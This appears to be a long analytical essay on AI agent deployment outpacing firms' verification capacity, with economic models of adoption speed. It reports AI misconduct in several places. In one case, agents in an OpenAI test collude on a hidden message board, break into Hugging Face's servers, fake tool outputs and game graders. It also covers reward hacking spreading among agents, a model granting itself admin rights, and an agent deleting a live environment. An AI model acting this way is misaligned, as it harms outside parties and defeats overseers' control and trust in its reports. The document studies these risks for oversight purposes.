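A firm can run several AI reviewers for little money, and they would make up for each other's misses if those misses were independent. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of defects. If their misses are independent, 4% of defects get past both (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If the second reviewer misses half of the defects the first missed, 10% get past both.

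A shared blind spot could produce that 10%. Suppose every copy of a reviewer misses the same 86 or so of every 1,000 defects, and independently misses one in eight of the rest. Each copy still misses about 200 in total, but adding copies soon stops helping because none of them can recognise those 86.

| Number of AI reviewers | Defects missed by all, if errors are independent | Defects missed by all, with the shared blind spot |
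|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 40 | 100 |
| 3 | 8 | 88 |
| 5 | Fewer than 1 | 86 |

When AI reviewers share a blind spot, a worse reviewer can be more useful than another copy of a good one. A person who catches only half of all defects, but whose misses are unrelated to the AI's, would leave 50 of the 100 defects that two AI reviewers missed. A third AI reviewer would leave 88.

Models do tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas picking at random among the three wrong options would produce agreement a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. A firm can't put the 60% into the calculation above,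 because those models are now old and the figure measures how often two wrong models agree, not the chance that one reviewer misses what another missed. But the finding gives some support to Catalini and colleagues' warning that an AI checking another AI may share its blind spots.

People make correlated errors as well. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programmers write the same program separately. Across a million tests, the programs failed on the same ones far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Adding human reviewers with similar training would therefore help less than multiplying their error rates suggests.

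Current practice often makes the problem worse. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own. A model that wrote a fault because it misunderstood the programming language may well miss the fault in review for the same reason. This could explain how some of Bun's regressions got past reviewers that were also Claude. Sumner hid the author's reasoning from the reviewers, which stops them from adopting a bad argument but doesn't give them knowledge the model lacks.

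Agents can also learn the same fault from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (November 2026) ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. The experiments covered six leading models and about 20,000 agents in total. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, and agents went on to cheat at new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

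Testing agents one at a time would then understate the risk. Suppose 2% of agents cheat when they work alone, but 20% do when they can see another agent's cheat. A firm that planned its checks around the first number could face up to ten times as many cheats as it expected. The cheats would also occur in clusters, so a small random sample could miss them by skipping the affected group. The firm could keep its reviewing agents from picking up the same habit by excluding them from the channels that the working agents use.

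### AI judges

Many outputs can't be tested or compared with anything. For these, a firm can write down a standard and have a model score each output against it. The standard for customer replies might require each one to answer the question, state the refund policy correctly and avoid promising anything the firm doesn't offer. The model can score thousands of replies an hour, and the firm can extend the standard when it finds a new kind of mistake.

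An AI judge's score doesn't prove that a reply is correct, and it can be biased. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A firm that uses one company's model both to write and to judge its replies may therefore get scores that are too high. The judge may also lack facts it needs, such as the firm's current refund policy.

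Letting agents retry makes an imperfect judge much less effective. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 5% of bad drafts. If its mistakes are independent, an agent that can't do a task but may submit up to ten different drafts has about a 40% chance of getting a bad one through. Limiting retries, or sending a task to a person after two failures, would reduce that chance.

### How far firms trust automated checks

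Surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat suggest that firms became more cautious in the summer of 2026. Among organisations that deploy autonomous agents, the share that let agents make some changes to live systems on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

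The two surveys reached different people, and the August one had only 140 respondents. Both drew on VentureBeat readers or panel members who chose to respond. More of the August respondents made the final decision on buying AI, but the share fell within that group too, from 88% to 61%. A real change of mind is plausible, but the 19-point fall in one month is probably partly due to who answered. The surveys also don't establish why firms became more cautious.

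Past failures may be one reason. Of the organisations that tested AI systems before release, 61% had seen at least one pass the tests and then fail in front of customers during the previous year. A low failure rate per release could produce that figure. If each release had a 2% chance of such a failure, a firm with 47 releases a year would have a 61% chance of at least one. Whether a 2% failure rate is acceptable depends on the consequences of the failures, which the survey didn't measure.

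The share of firms using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between the two surveys. But 30% of August respondents expected human review to be the reliability investment that would grow most over the next year, while 21% named automated evaluation. Many of these firms seem to want automated results as evidence for a person who makes the final decision. Their output would then depend on how many decisions people can make, but good evidence could make each decision much quicker.

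## What goes wrong when deployment outruns verification?

When a firm deploys agents faster than it can check their work, the harms differ in who suffers them and how soon anyone notices. Firms have the least reason to prevent harms that appear late and fall on outsiders, which is the externality Catalini and colleagues describe.

| Harm | Who bears it first | When it usually shows |
|---|---|---|
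| An agent breaks one of the firm's own systems | The firm's staff | Minutes to hours |
| Hidden defects build up in code or records | Nobody at first, then the firm and its customers | Weeks to years |
| An agent's action harms customers or other organisations | People outside the firm | Hours to weeks |
| Staff no longer understand or control what agents do | The firm, then anyone who relies on it | Often only when something else fails |

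### The outages at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, a cost-tracking tool for customers failed in one of the 39 regions of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. GeekWire sets out two accounts of the failure. The Financial Times (FT), citing four people familiar with the matter, reported a 13-hour interruption. In the FT's account, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes without human intervention, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

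Amazon attributed the failure to an employee who had set access permissions wrongly, and argued that any tool could have caused the same problem. It also said no customers had contacted it about the interruption. The two accounts are largely compatible, since an engineer could have given the agent too much access and the agent could then have used it destructively. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which customers use.

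A person who saw a plan to delete a live system would probably have stopped it. But a request for approval might not have been enough, since most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion without anyone having to review the plan. The case therefore supports limiting what an agent may do more than limiting how much work it produces.

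The dispute over the next outages is harder to settle. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail site had four incidents of the highest severity in one week in March 2026. During one, shoppers couldn't check out or see prices for six hours. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 22,000 users complained to an outage-tracking site, and that Amazon blamed "a software code deployment".

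The FT obtained an internal Amazon briefing that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the causes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* summarises the FT's report that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. Roytburg adds that the FT saw two versions of a document for the meeting about the outages, and someone had removed the reference to AI from the later one. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

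Amazon denied much of this. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that it had introduced no new approval rule. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also called the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with that description. It pointed out that the FT had corrected some of its original claims.

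Part of the disagreement may be over terminology. An engineer who asks an AI for advice and then writes the code by hand has made an AI-assisted change but has not used AI-written code. This distinction could explain one incident, but not the reported trend or the approval rule. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes that Amazon provided no data outsiders could use to analyse the causes. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October and January, so even a real rise in incidents might have come from losing experienced staff.

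If Amazon's account is right, ordinary code review might not have caught the error, because the reviewer would have needed to know the wiki was out of date. A senior engineer would be more likely to know, but keeping the wiki current would help everyone who used it. By Amazon's account, AI played no role in the other incidents, though better testing before release might have prevented them.

The approval rule, if it existed, would have limited output to what senior staff had time to approve. Suppose one senior engineer approves changes for eight colleagues who each make ten AI-assisted changes a week. At 20 minutes per change, approvals would take the engineer nearly 27 hours a week.

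### Defects that nobody has found yet

Unlike outages, many defects stay hidden until an unusual input or an attacker exposes them. A firm that increases its output can therefore add defects for months before a problem appears in its records.

Suppose a firm introduces ten hidden defects a week and each week finds 5% of those still in its code. The number of hidden defects will level off at 200, and the firm will find ten a week. The firm then triples its output by using agents whose work is as good as its engineers', so it introduces 30 defects a week. Four weeks later it is finding about 14 a week, so a manager would see a rise of less than 40% even though the firm is introducing three times as many defects. After six months the firm would be finding about 25 a week, with nearly 500 still hidden.

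The delay is longer for defects that are harder to find. If the firm found only 1% of them a week, as it might with obscure security flaws, discoveries would rise by 8% in the first four weeks. A stable rate of reported faults soon after a large deployment is therefore weak evidence that the changes are sound. The firm would learn more by having experts closely examine a random sample of changes, then multiplying the sample's defect rate by the total number of changes.

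### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on a set of cybersecurity problems called ExploitGym, in an environment that OpenAI intended to be isolated from the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

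In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately used an unauthorised message board to help one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, and their report mainly covers 7 to 13 July. Forlini (2026) gives the number of messages as 70,000 in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

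Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the findings, explains that within four hours the agents could produce the answer to any problem without solving it. They then spent days trying to make these answers look legitimate. In their written reasoning, the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked so they could trick it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scoring did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the break-in could not have raised the agents' scores.

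Much of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets inside OpenAI. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before July. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and its shorter public account.

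| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet | Leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
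| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in the next day |

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first observation and the alert that led OpenAI to discover what was happening. Staff who knew that the test involved hacking may not have thought signs of hacking were unusual. In early July, the security team fixed the damaged service, which also erased the message board. The leaders in charge did not yet understand what the agents had been using it for, and a new board appeared within days.

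OpenAI needed to check what the agents did, because many of their answers were correct and checking those more would not have helped. Nobody could have done this by reading alone, since the 70,000 messages would take one person about 194 hours at ten seconds each. Automated monitoring could have kept up, and OpenAI states in its technical report that the safeguards it uses in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, OpenAI had the capacity to verify and did not use it in this test. METR did not assess that claim, because the scope it agreed with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards.

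Detection would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. The people who received the June alert identified its source but let the test continue. Naito's division of review into triage, judgment and response fits this case well, because OpenAI's failure came mostly after the first sign was found. A limit based on how many alerts staff could read would not have addressed that failure. A rule that testing must stop until someone explains any unauthorised access might have prevented the break-in.

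The agents' records were not fully reliable either. In more than 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the investigators examined, agents had deliberately faked a tool's output. The cases Greenblatt describes were easy to spot, and the investigators did not see agents successfully alter the underlying records. Still, a firm that verifies an agent's work from a log needs to keep that log where the agent cannot change it.

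### Why incident counts do not give a rate

Amazon and OpenAI run a great many agents, so their failures do not show how often such failures happen. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, and Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. These cases make it unlikely that the Hugging Face incident was a freak event. But nobody has published the number of agent tasks over the same period, so a failure rate cannot be calculated.

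To tell whether AI-assisted changes are riskier than others, a firm needs to know how many changes AI assisted as well as how many incidents involved them. Suppose a firm has ten serious incidents in a quarter, and six involve AI-assisted changes. If AI assisted 800 of the firm's 1,000 changes, 0.75% of those changes caused an incident, compared with 2% of the other 200, so AI-assisted changes would be safer. If AI assisted only 400 changes, the rates would be 1.5% and 0.67%, and AI-assisted changes would be more than twice as risky. The firm would also need to adjust these rates if engineers gave AI the easier or harder work.

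Public databases mostly collect news stories, so their counts also depend on what journalists cover. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an entry in an international monitor, attributes the outages to inadequate review of AI-generated code and lists AWS among the affected services. Amazon disputes both points for the March incidents, so a researcher who counted entries like this one would be accepting one side of an unresolved dispute. The entry's summary is AI-generated, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as an official view.

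The closest thing to an incident rate is still the revert rate at the firm He and colleagues studied. It did not rise as AI use grew, but it misses unnoticed faults and does not measure severity. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones. If the logs also recorded how many tasks agents performed, and with what authority, researchers could use them to check whether incidents become more frequent when a firm deploys more AI work than it can verify.

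### Verification inside AI laboratories

AI laboratories use agents to do the research behind their next models. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best outside evidence on how much this speeds up the laboratories. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

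METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from every developer included, the estimate falls to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

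Lorica reports that METR is confident the change is not explained by faster growth in computing power for training. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI assistance would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so it alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7.

This is evidence against the idea that verification tightly limits what a firm can gain from agents, at least on well-specified tasks. A research laboratory has a lot of work that only experts can judge, yet Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up considerably. METR also found no obvious bottleneck ahead, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't see whether METR considered human review. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details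 could help other developers move faster.

Anthropic might also have kept up its pace by checking less. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, cites Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If a contributor used to spend five hours a week reviewing code, reviewing eight times as much to the same depth would take 40 hours, a full working week. Automated tools must therefore be doing much of the reviewing, or people must be reading much less closely, or both. Kwa's own calculation of what the extra code implies for research output came with a note that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

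*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* collects what the companies have said about this. Anthropic reported that its researchers now spend more time reviewing and directing agents than writing code, and Google reported using AI in "almost all work that involves writing code". Agents often have much the same permissions as employees, and METR knows of no company that strictly requires people to oversee what agents do. No laboratory seems to have published the share of its agents' work that a person examines.

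If people examine less of the work, they may also lose track of how their systems function. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits because of this concern. The loss would be hard to see while the agents performed well, but it would matter when something failed and the staff had to repair it without those agents.

### How an error could reach later models

Bad agent work affects the products that contain it at any firm, but in an AI laboratory it can also change how future agents behave. Models learn partly by reinforcement, in which an automated grader scores their attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If an agent writes a grader that can be fooled and nobody notices, the next model learns to fool it. A grader that rewarded cheating in 2% of a million attempts would reinforce cheating 20,000 times.

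OpenAI found something like this after the break-in. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program copied the original instead and received a high reward. Attempts to get around restrictions became more common over a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack. That model had also trained while the unauthorised message board and internet access were available. OpenAI thinks the training may have contributed to the agents' behaviour in July, when they attacked another company, though it can't be sure how much. Staff had seen part of the fault in the training environment in May.

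Errors can also pass between models through the systems they share. Axios reports that on 19 July another OpenAI model, in a separate test, found access keys left behind by earlier agents and used them to give itself administrator rights. Removing those agents would not have removed the keys. Mistakes in the software used to evaluate models could be worse, because they would hide faults in every model a laboratory tested with it.

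Faster research leaves less time to find such errors. If OpenAI's models were improving at the rate METR estimated for Anthropic, the eight weeks it took to understand the warning signs would bring as much progress as about fifteen weeks did before. More models would therefore inherit a fault before anyone corrected it, unless detection sped up too.

### Monitoring and staged release

Many people at the labs think they can contain these risks without a person checking everything. In a staged release, a company uses a model internally, then gives it to a few customers, and offers it widely only if no serious problem appears. Automated monitors examine what agents do and alert staff to anything suspicious. After the break-in, OpenAI locked away the main model, delayed some training, isolated its tests more strictly and expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning.

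Some evidence supports this view. In its reviews, METR has broadly agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's existing models was low. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against efforts to stop it. OpenAI did eventually stop the agents in July, which is consistent with that conclusion.

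Staged release protects customers from a model that hasn't reached them yet, but the July agents harmed Hugging Face before any release. Internal use is also deployment, and agents used internally often have fewer safeguards and more access than customers' agents. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Its findings depended on companies' cooperation, because participants could redact information about themselves and withdraw without public notice.

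The evidence for monitoring is weaker than it may look. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, its monitors found many earlier examples of bad behaviour, but OpenAI had first improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. The review shows that the monitors can recognise behaviour OpenAI already knows about, which is useful, but not that they would catch a new kind in time.

Outside review is slower than both the agents and the monitors. METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of newer evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed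 Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published that finding in November, almost four months later.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a separate threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the Anthropic assessment, thought in early November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In a securities filing earlier that week, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" it.

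## What does economic theory say about how fast to deploy?

Deploying too fast can cause failures like those at Amazon and OpenAI, but a firm that holds back gives up whatever its agents would have earned. Economists have modelled this trade-off, mostly for a whole society adopting AI rather than one firm deploying agents. Their answers differ because they make different assumptions about how people discover that a technology is harmful and whether they can then stop using it.

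### A two-period example

Suppose a firm could hand a process over to agents for two periods, and there is a 20% chance that the agents are harmful. Under full deployment, the firm gains 10 a period if they are safe and loses 40 a period if they are harmful. Its average gain is zero (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0), so it can profit only by finding out whether the agents are safe and acting on the answer.

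If the firm can find out whether the agents are safe just by waiting, it can deploy them in the second period only if they are. Waiting is then worth 8 on average. But if the firm can find out only by using the agents, it learns nothing by waiting, so waiting is worth nothing. Deploying at once would show whether they are safe, but the firm benefits from knowing this only if it can still withdraw them.

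The table shows the average total gain over both periods. It includes a pilot covering 10% of the process, both in the case where the pilot always exposes harm and in the case where it has only a 10% chance of doing so.

| What reveals harm | Can the firm withdraw? | Deploy fully at once | Wait one period | Pilot that always exposes harm | Pilot with a 10% chance of exposing harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
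| Time | Yes | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Time | No | 0 | 8 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Only use | Yes | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Only use | No | 0 | 0 | 7.2 | 0.72 |

### When time reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a case like the one in the second row, where waiting is best. In their model, many industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses (a disaster), and some industries would then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, no matter how many industries have adopted the technology. The damage from a disaster also grows as the technology becomes more capable.

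An industry should adopt once

*extra output this year > D × S × loss*

where *D* is the chance of a disaster this year, *S* is the chance that the industry can't switch back, and *loss* is the present value of everything it would lose by being stuck. In their numerical example, *D* starts at 1% and *S* is 50%, so the extra output must exceed 0.5% of the loss. As years pass safely, *D* falls and more industries meet the condition, beginning with those where the technology would do least damage. The best path is therefore gradual, usually slow at first and faster later.

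Faster technical progress can make it best to adopt a new technology more slowly. In the example, the best path reaches full adoption in about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and in almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Faster progress makes a disaster more damaging. It also makes the distant future matter more, so a few years' delay is a small loss by comparison.

These figures are a poor guide to how long a firm should wait. Part of the delay arises because the new technology starts out no better than the old one. The gap between 40 and 60 years also depends heavily on the model's 4% discount rate. A permanent loss that grows with the technology counts as 71 times its current annual size when growth is 2.6%, but 500 times when growth is 3.8%, because 3.8% is so close to the discount rate. Under the condition, the least harmful industries should start after about nine years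 with faster progress and 18 years with slower progress. Faster progress therefore makes the first adoption earlier and the last adoption later.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that the result also reverses when the damage is smaller than the technology's output, so that faster progress calls for faster adoption. The damage is probably that small for a firm whose agents write product descriptions, but it may not be for one whose agents control a chemical plant.

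### When only use reveals the harm

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024; final version 2025) challenges the assumption that time alone reveals harms. In the model, the chance of discovering harm equals the share of full adoption, so half adoption has a 50% chance of exposing it, and waiting without adopting has none.

If society can withdraw the technology, the best choice is full adoption or none. A pilot limits the harm but is also less likely to reveal it. The prospect of learning can justify a risk that would otherwise be too high. If the chance of harm in the example is 30%, full deployment loses 5 on average in the first period but gains 7 in the second, because the firm continues only if the agents are safe, for a total gain of 2. Learning raises the highest chance of harm the firm can accept from 20% to about 33%.

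If society can't withdraw, a larger pilot is more likely to expose harm but leaves more of the harm in place. With the original 20% chance of harm, the best pilot covers half the process and is worth 2. The 10% pilot is worth only 0.72, because it usually fails to expose the harm and the firm then deploys fully. Gans finds that learning makes an optimist more cautious in this case, while a pessimist who would otherwise stay out may adopt a little to learn.

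If the pilot always exposes harm, it is worth ten times as much, or 7.2. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) allows for this by assuming that a limited release is certain to produce information once it reaches some threshold size. The paper cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of the Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real example of releasing a system to a few users to learn about its risks.

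The right size for a pilot therefore depends on the harm. If agents misread a common type of invoice, a 10% pilot will almost certainly reveal it. But if criminals will attack the system only once it handles enough money to be worth the trouble, even a 50% pilot might not reveal the threat. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage. This is good advice for problems like the invoice errors, but less reliable for attacks that begin only at a larger scale.

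The ability to undo a deployment can also be worth a lot. In the last row of the table, under Gans's assumption about learning, the firm can get at most 2. If it could undo the deployment, it could get 8, so it should be willing to pay up to 6 for whatever makes that possible, such as backups or a trained fallback team. If a 10% pilot always exposed the harm, the same ability would be worth only 0.8.

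### When both time and use reveal the harm

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. In each period, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology, and it can't scale back later. Its regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or its exact preferences, but does know that the firm is at least as willing to take risks as society is. The firm might be more willing because it ignores harm to others, for example, or because it would earn unusually large profits if all goes well.

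They find that the regulator should set an adaptive speed limit, which caps how much the firm can scale up in each period and is adjusted as new information arrives. Suppose a regulator lets a bank's agents make up to 20% of its loan decisions this year. Next year's cap might rise to 40% if no serious problem emerges, or stay at 20% if one does. The bank can always expand more slowly without a penalty.

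The cap works because a firm that is keener on risk than society would go slower than the cap only if it had bad news or expected to learn something important, and society would then want it to go slower too. A firm that wants to exceed the cap may have good news or may just be reckless, and the regulator can't tell which. The cap gives the best worst-case guarantee across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences it might have. It is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would still want to keep later.

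A rule that is best in the worst case can still perform poorly on average, because it sometimes stops a firm that has good reason to go faster. The model also leaves out firms that adopt AI more slowly than is best for society, as a hospital might if it receives little of the benefit from better diagnosis. A cap would not speed these firms up. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the caps should be or who should set them, and they suggest that AI may not need any such policy for some time.

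### How close a verification limit comes

None of these models includes verification capacity. But like the adaptive cap, a limit based on that capacity sets a maximum without forcing the firm to reach it, and it can rise over time. It also provides the monitoring that Gans assumes in arguing for speed, since use often reveals harm only if someone is looking. OpenAI's agents, for example, produced warning signs for nearly eight weeks before anyone understood them.

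Suppose the firm in the example can withdraw its agents, and the chance of harm is 25%. Full deployment loses 2.5 on average in the first period. If the firm is certain to notice any harm, it gains an average of 7.5 in the second period, for a total of 5. If it checks only a tenth of the work, it has a 10% chance of noticing harm. It then learns too little to justify continuing, so its best choice is to stop after the first period with the average loss of 2.5. Fast deployment therefore makes sense in this example only if the firm can verify enough of the agents' work.

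However, a firm can learn whether its agents are harmful with much less checking than it would need to catch every error, because a small random sample can reveal a common fault no matter how many outputs the firm produces. The economic models are about learning, so they support deploying agents no faster than the firm can learn whether those agents are harmful. This is a weaker limit than a requirement to verify every output.

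A limit that requires a firm to verify every output is too strict when harm is small, quick to appear and easy to undo. It is also too strict when a long, clean record has made harm unlikely, because the limit depends on the number of reviewers, which doesn't change with the record. The firm could respond by requiring less checking. If a good record justified checking only one output in four, the ten engineers in the opening example could support 800 outputs a week instead of 200. If they then found a serious problem, the firm could go back to checking everything, and the limit would return to 200. This would make the limit respond to evidence, as Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap does.

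Without that adjustment, the limit can also be too loose. A firm that doubles its reviewers could double its deployment even if last month's checks found more errors than ever. Checking outputs also misses some harms. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that they harmed learning. A school could verify that every answer its AI tutor gave was correct and still not notice that pupils were learning less. To detect this, it would need to compare their progress over time with that of pupils without the tutor, and expand the tutor's use slowly enough to act on the result.

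### The cost of waiting

In the original example, full deployment in the first period is worth 0 on average, so waiting loses nothing. If the chance of harm is 10%, full deployment in that period is worth 5. A firm that can't withdraw but can learn by waiting then gets 10 on average by deploying immediately and 9 by waiting, so it should deploy immediately. Waiting is better only if the chance of harm is above about 11%.

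How long the firm expects to use the agents also matters. With ten periods instead of two, and one period of waiting still enough to reveal the truth, the firm should wait if the chance of harm is above about 2.4%. By waiting, it gives up one period of gains but could avoid nine or ten periods of losses. The case for checking first is therefore strongest for deployments that a firm expects to keep for years and can't easily undo.

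Delay can also harm people outside the firm. If agents could find test results that doctors had overlooked, patients would be harmed while the hospital held off on using the agents until it could check them. Gans also cites a study in which patents on medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible, which suggests that even the prospect of stricter rules can discourage innovation. In the separate debate over frontier models, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that learning first isn't always best either, partly because stronger models can make safety research more productive.

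A firm can reduce the cost of waiting by expanding its capacity to verify. If holding work back costs $10,000 a week and enough extra checking to release it costs $3,000, the firm should buy the checking. Limiting deployment to what the firm can verify is expensive mainly when it can't add capacity quickly, perhaps because few people have the expertise or its own staff have to learn on the job.

### Capacity that grows through use

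Strictly limiting deployment to what a firm can verify could trap it in the lockout that Cohen and Levinthal describe, since a firm with no capacity to verify AI work would deploy no agents and so never build that capacity.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a single firm that can deploy fully, run a pilot or wait. Full deployment earns money immediately, but the firm may capture only part of later improvements in AI because it has built its systems around today's models. If the firm waits, it spends nothing but learns nothing. A pilot costs money but builds the firm's own capability, including its ability to evaluate outputs, and lets it decide later whether to deploy.

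In one of Tewari's illustrations, the firm expects AI to be 80% better by the second period. If a system built today would capture a fifth of that improvement, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and full deployment −0.098. If it would capture four-fifths, full deployment is worth 0.358 and is the best choice. Faster progress can therefore favour committing later because today's system would become outdated. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster progress can also favour committing later, but because the system would do more damage.

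The pilot does well in this illustration partly because Tewari assumes it raises the firm's capability by half for 6% of the cost of full deployment. Many pilots would teach a firm much less. Tewari also discloses working for a firm that invests in AI. Still, the model gives a useful test: a pilot is better than waiting only if the lasting capability it builds is worth more than the pilot costs. Learning the quirks of one AI system's interface would add little to that capability, but a set of difficult past cases with known answers would remain useful when the system changed.

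A firm can often avoid the trap by having agents work without letting their work take effect. An insurer could have agents draft decisions on claims that its staff were already deciding, then compare the drafts with the staff's decisions. It would learn from realistic use, and a wrong draft would harm nobody. Claimants might behave differently once they knew that agents were making the decisions, so the comparison wouldn't reveal everything. Gans makes a similar point about laboratory tests, which can miss how people adapt to a technology. The insurer would still need a small live pilot, but its reviewers would already have seen many of the agents' mistakes.

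### Rivals who do not wait

Competition makes waiting more expensive, so Tewari subtracts a cost for it from the value of waiting or running a pilot. In the second row of the table, waiting is worth 8 more than deploying, so it remains the better choice unless the delay loses the firm more than 8 in business. That is 80% of what a safe, full deployment earns in a period. A firm could lose that much in a market where customers rarely switch supplier. In other markets, it could catch up later and would meanwhile learn from its rivals' mistakes.

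Sometimes each firm would slow down if the others did. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic as saying in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it. In their model, two firms develop a technology that might cause a disaster and permanently end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, they stop at or before a definite point. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may continue until the disaster happens. If each firm thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops, and trust is low enough, both always continue.

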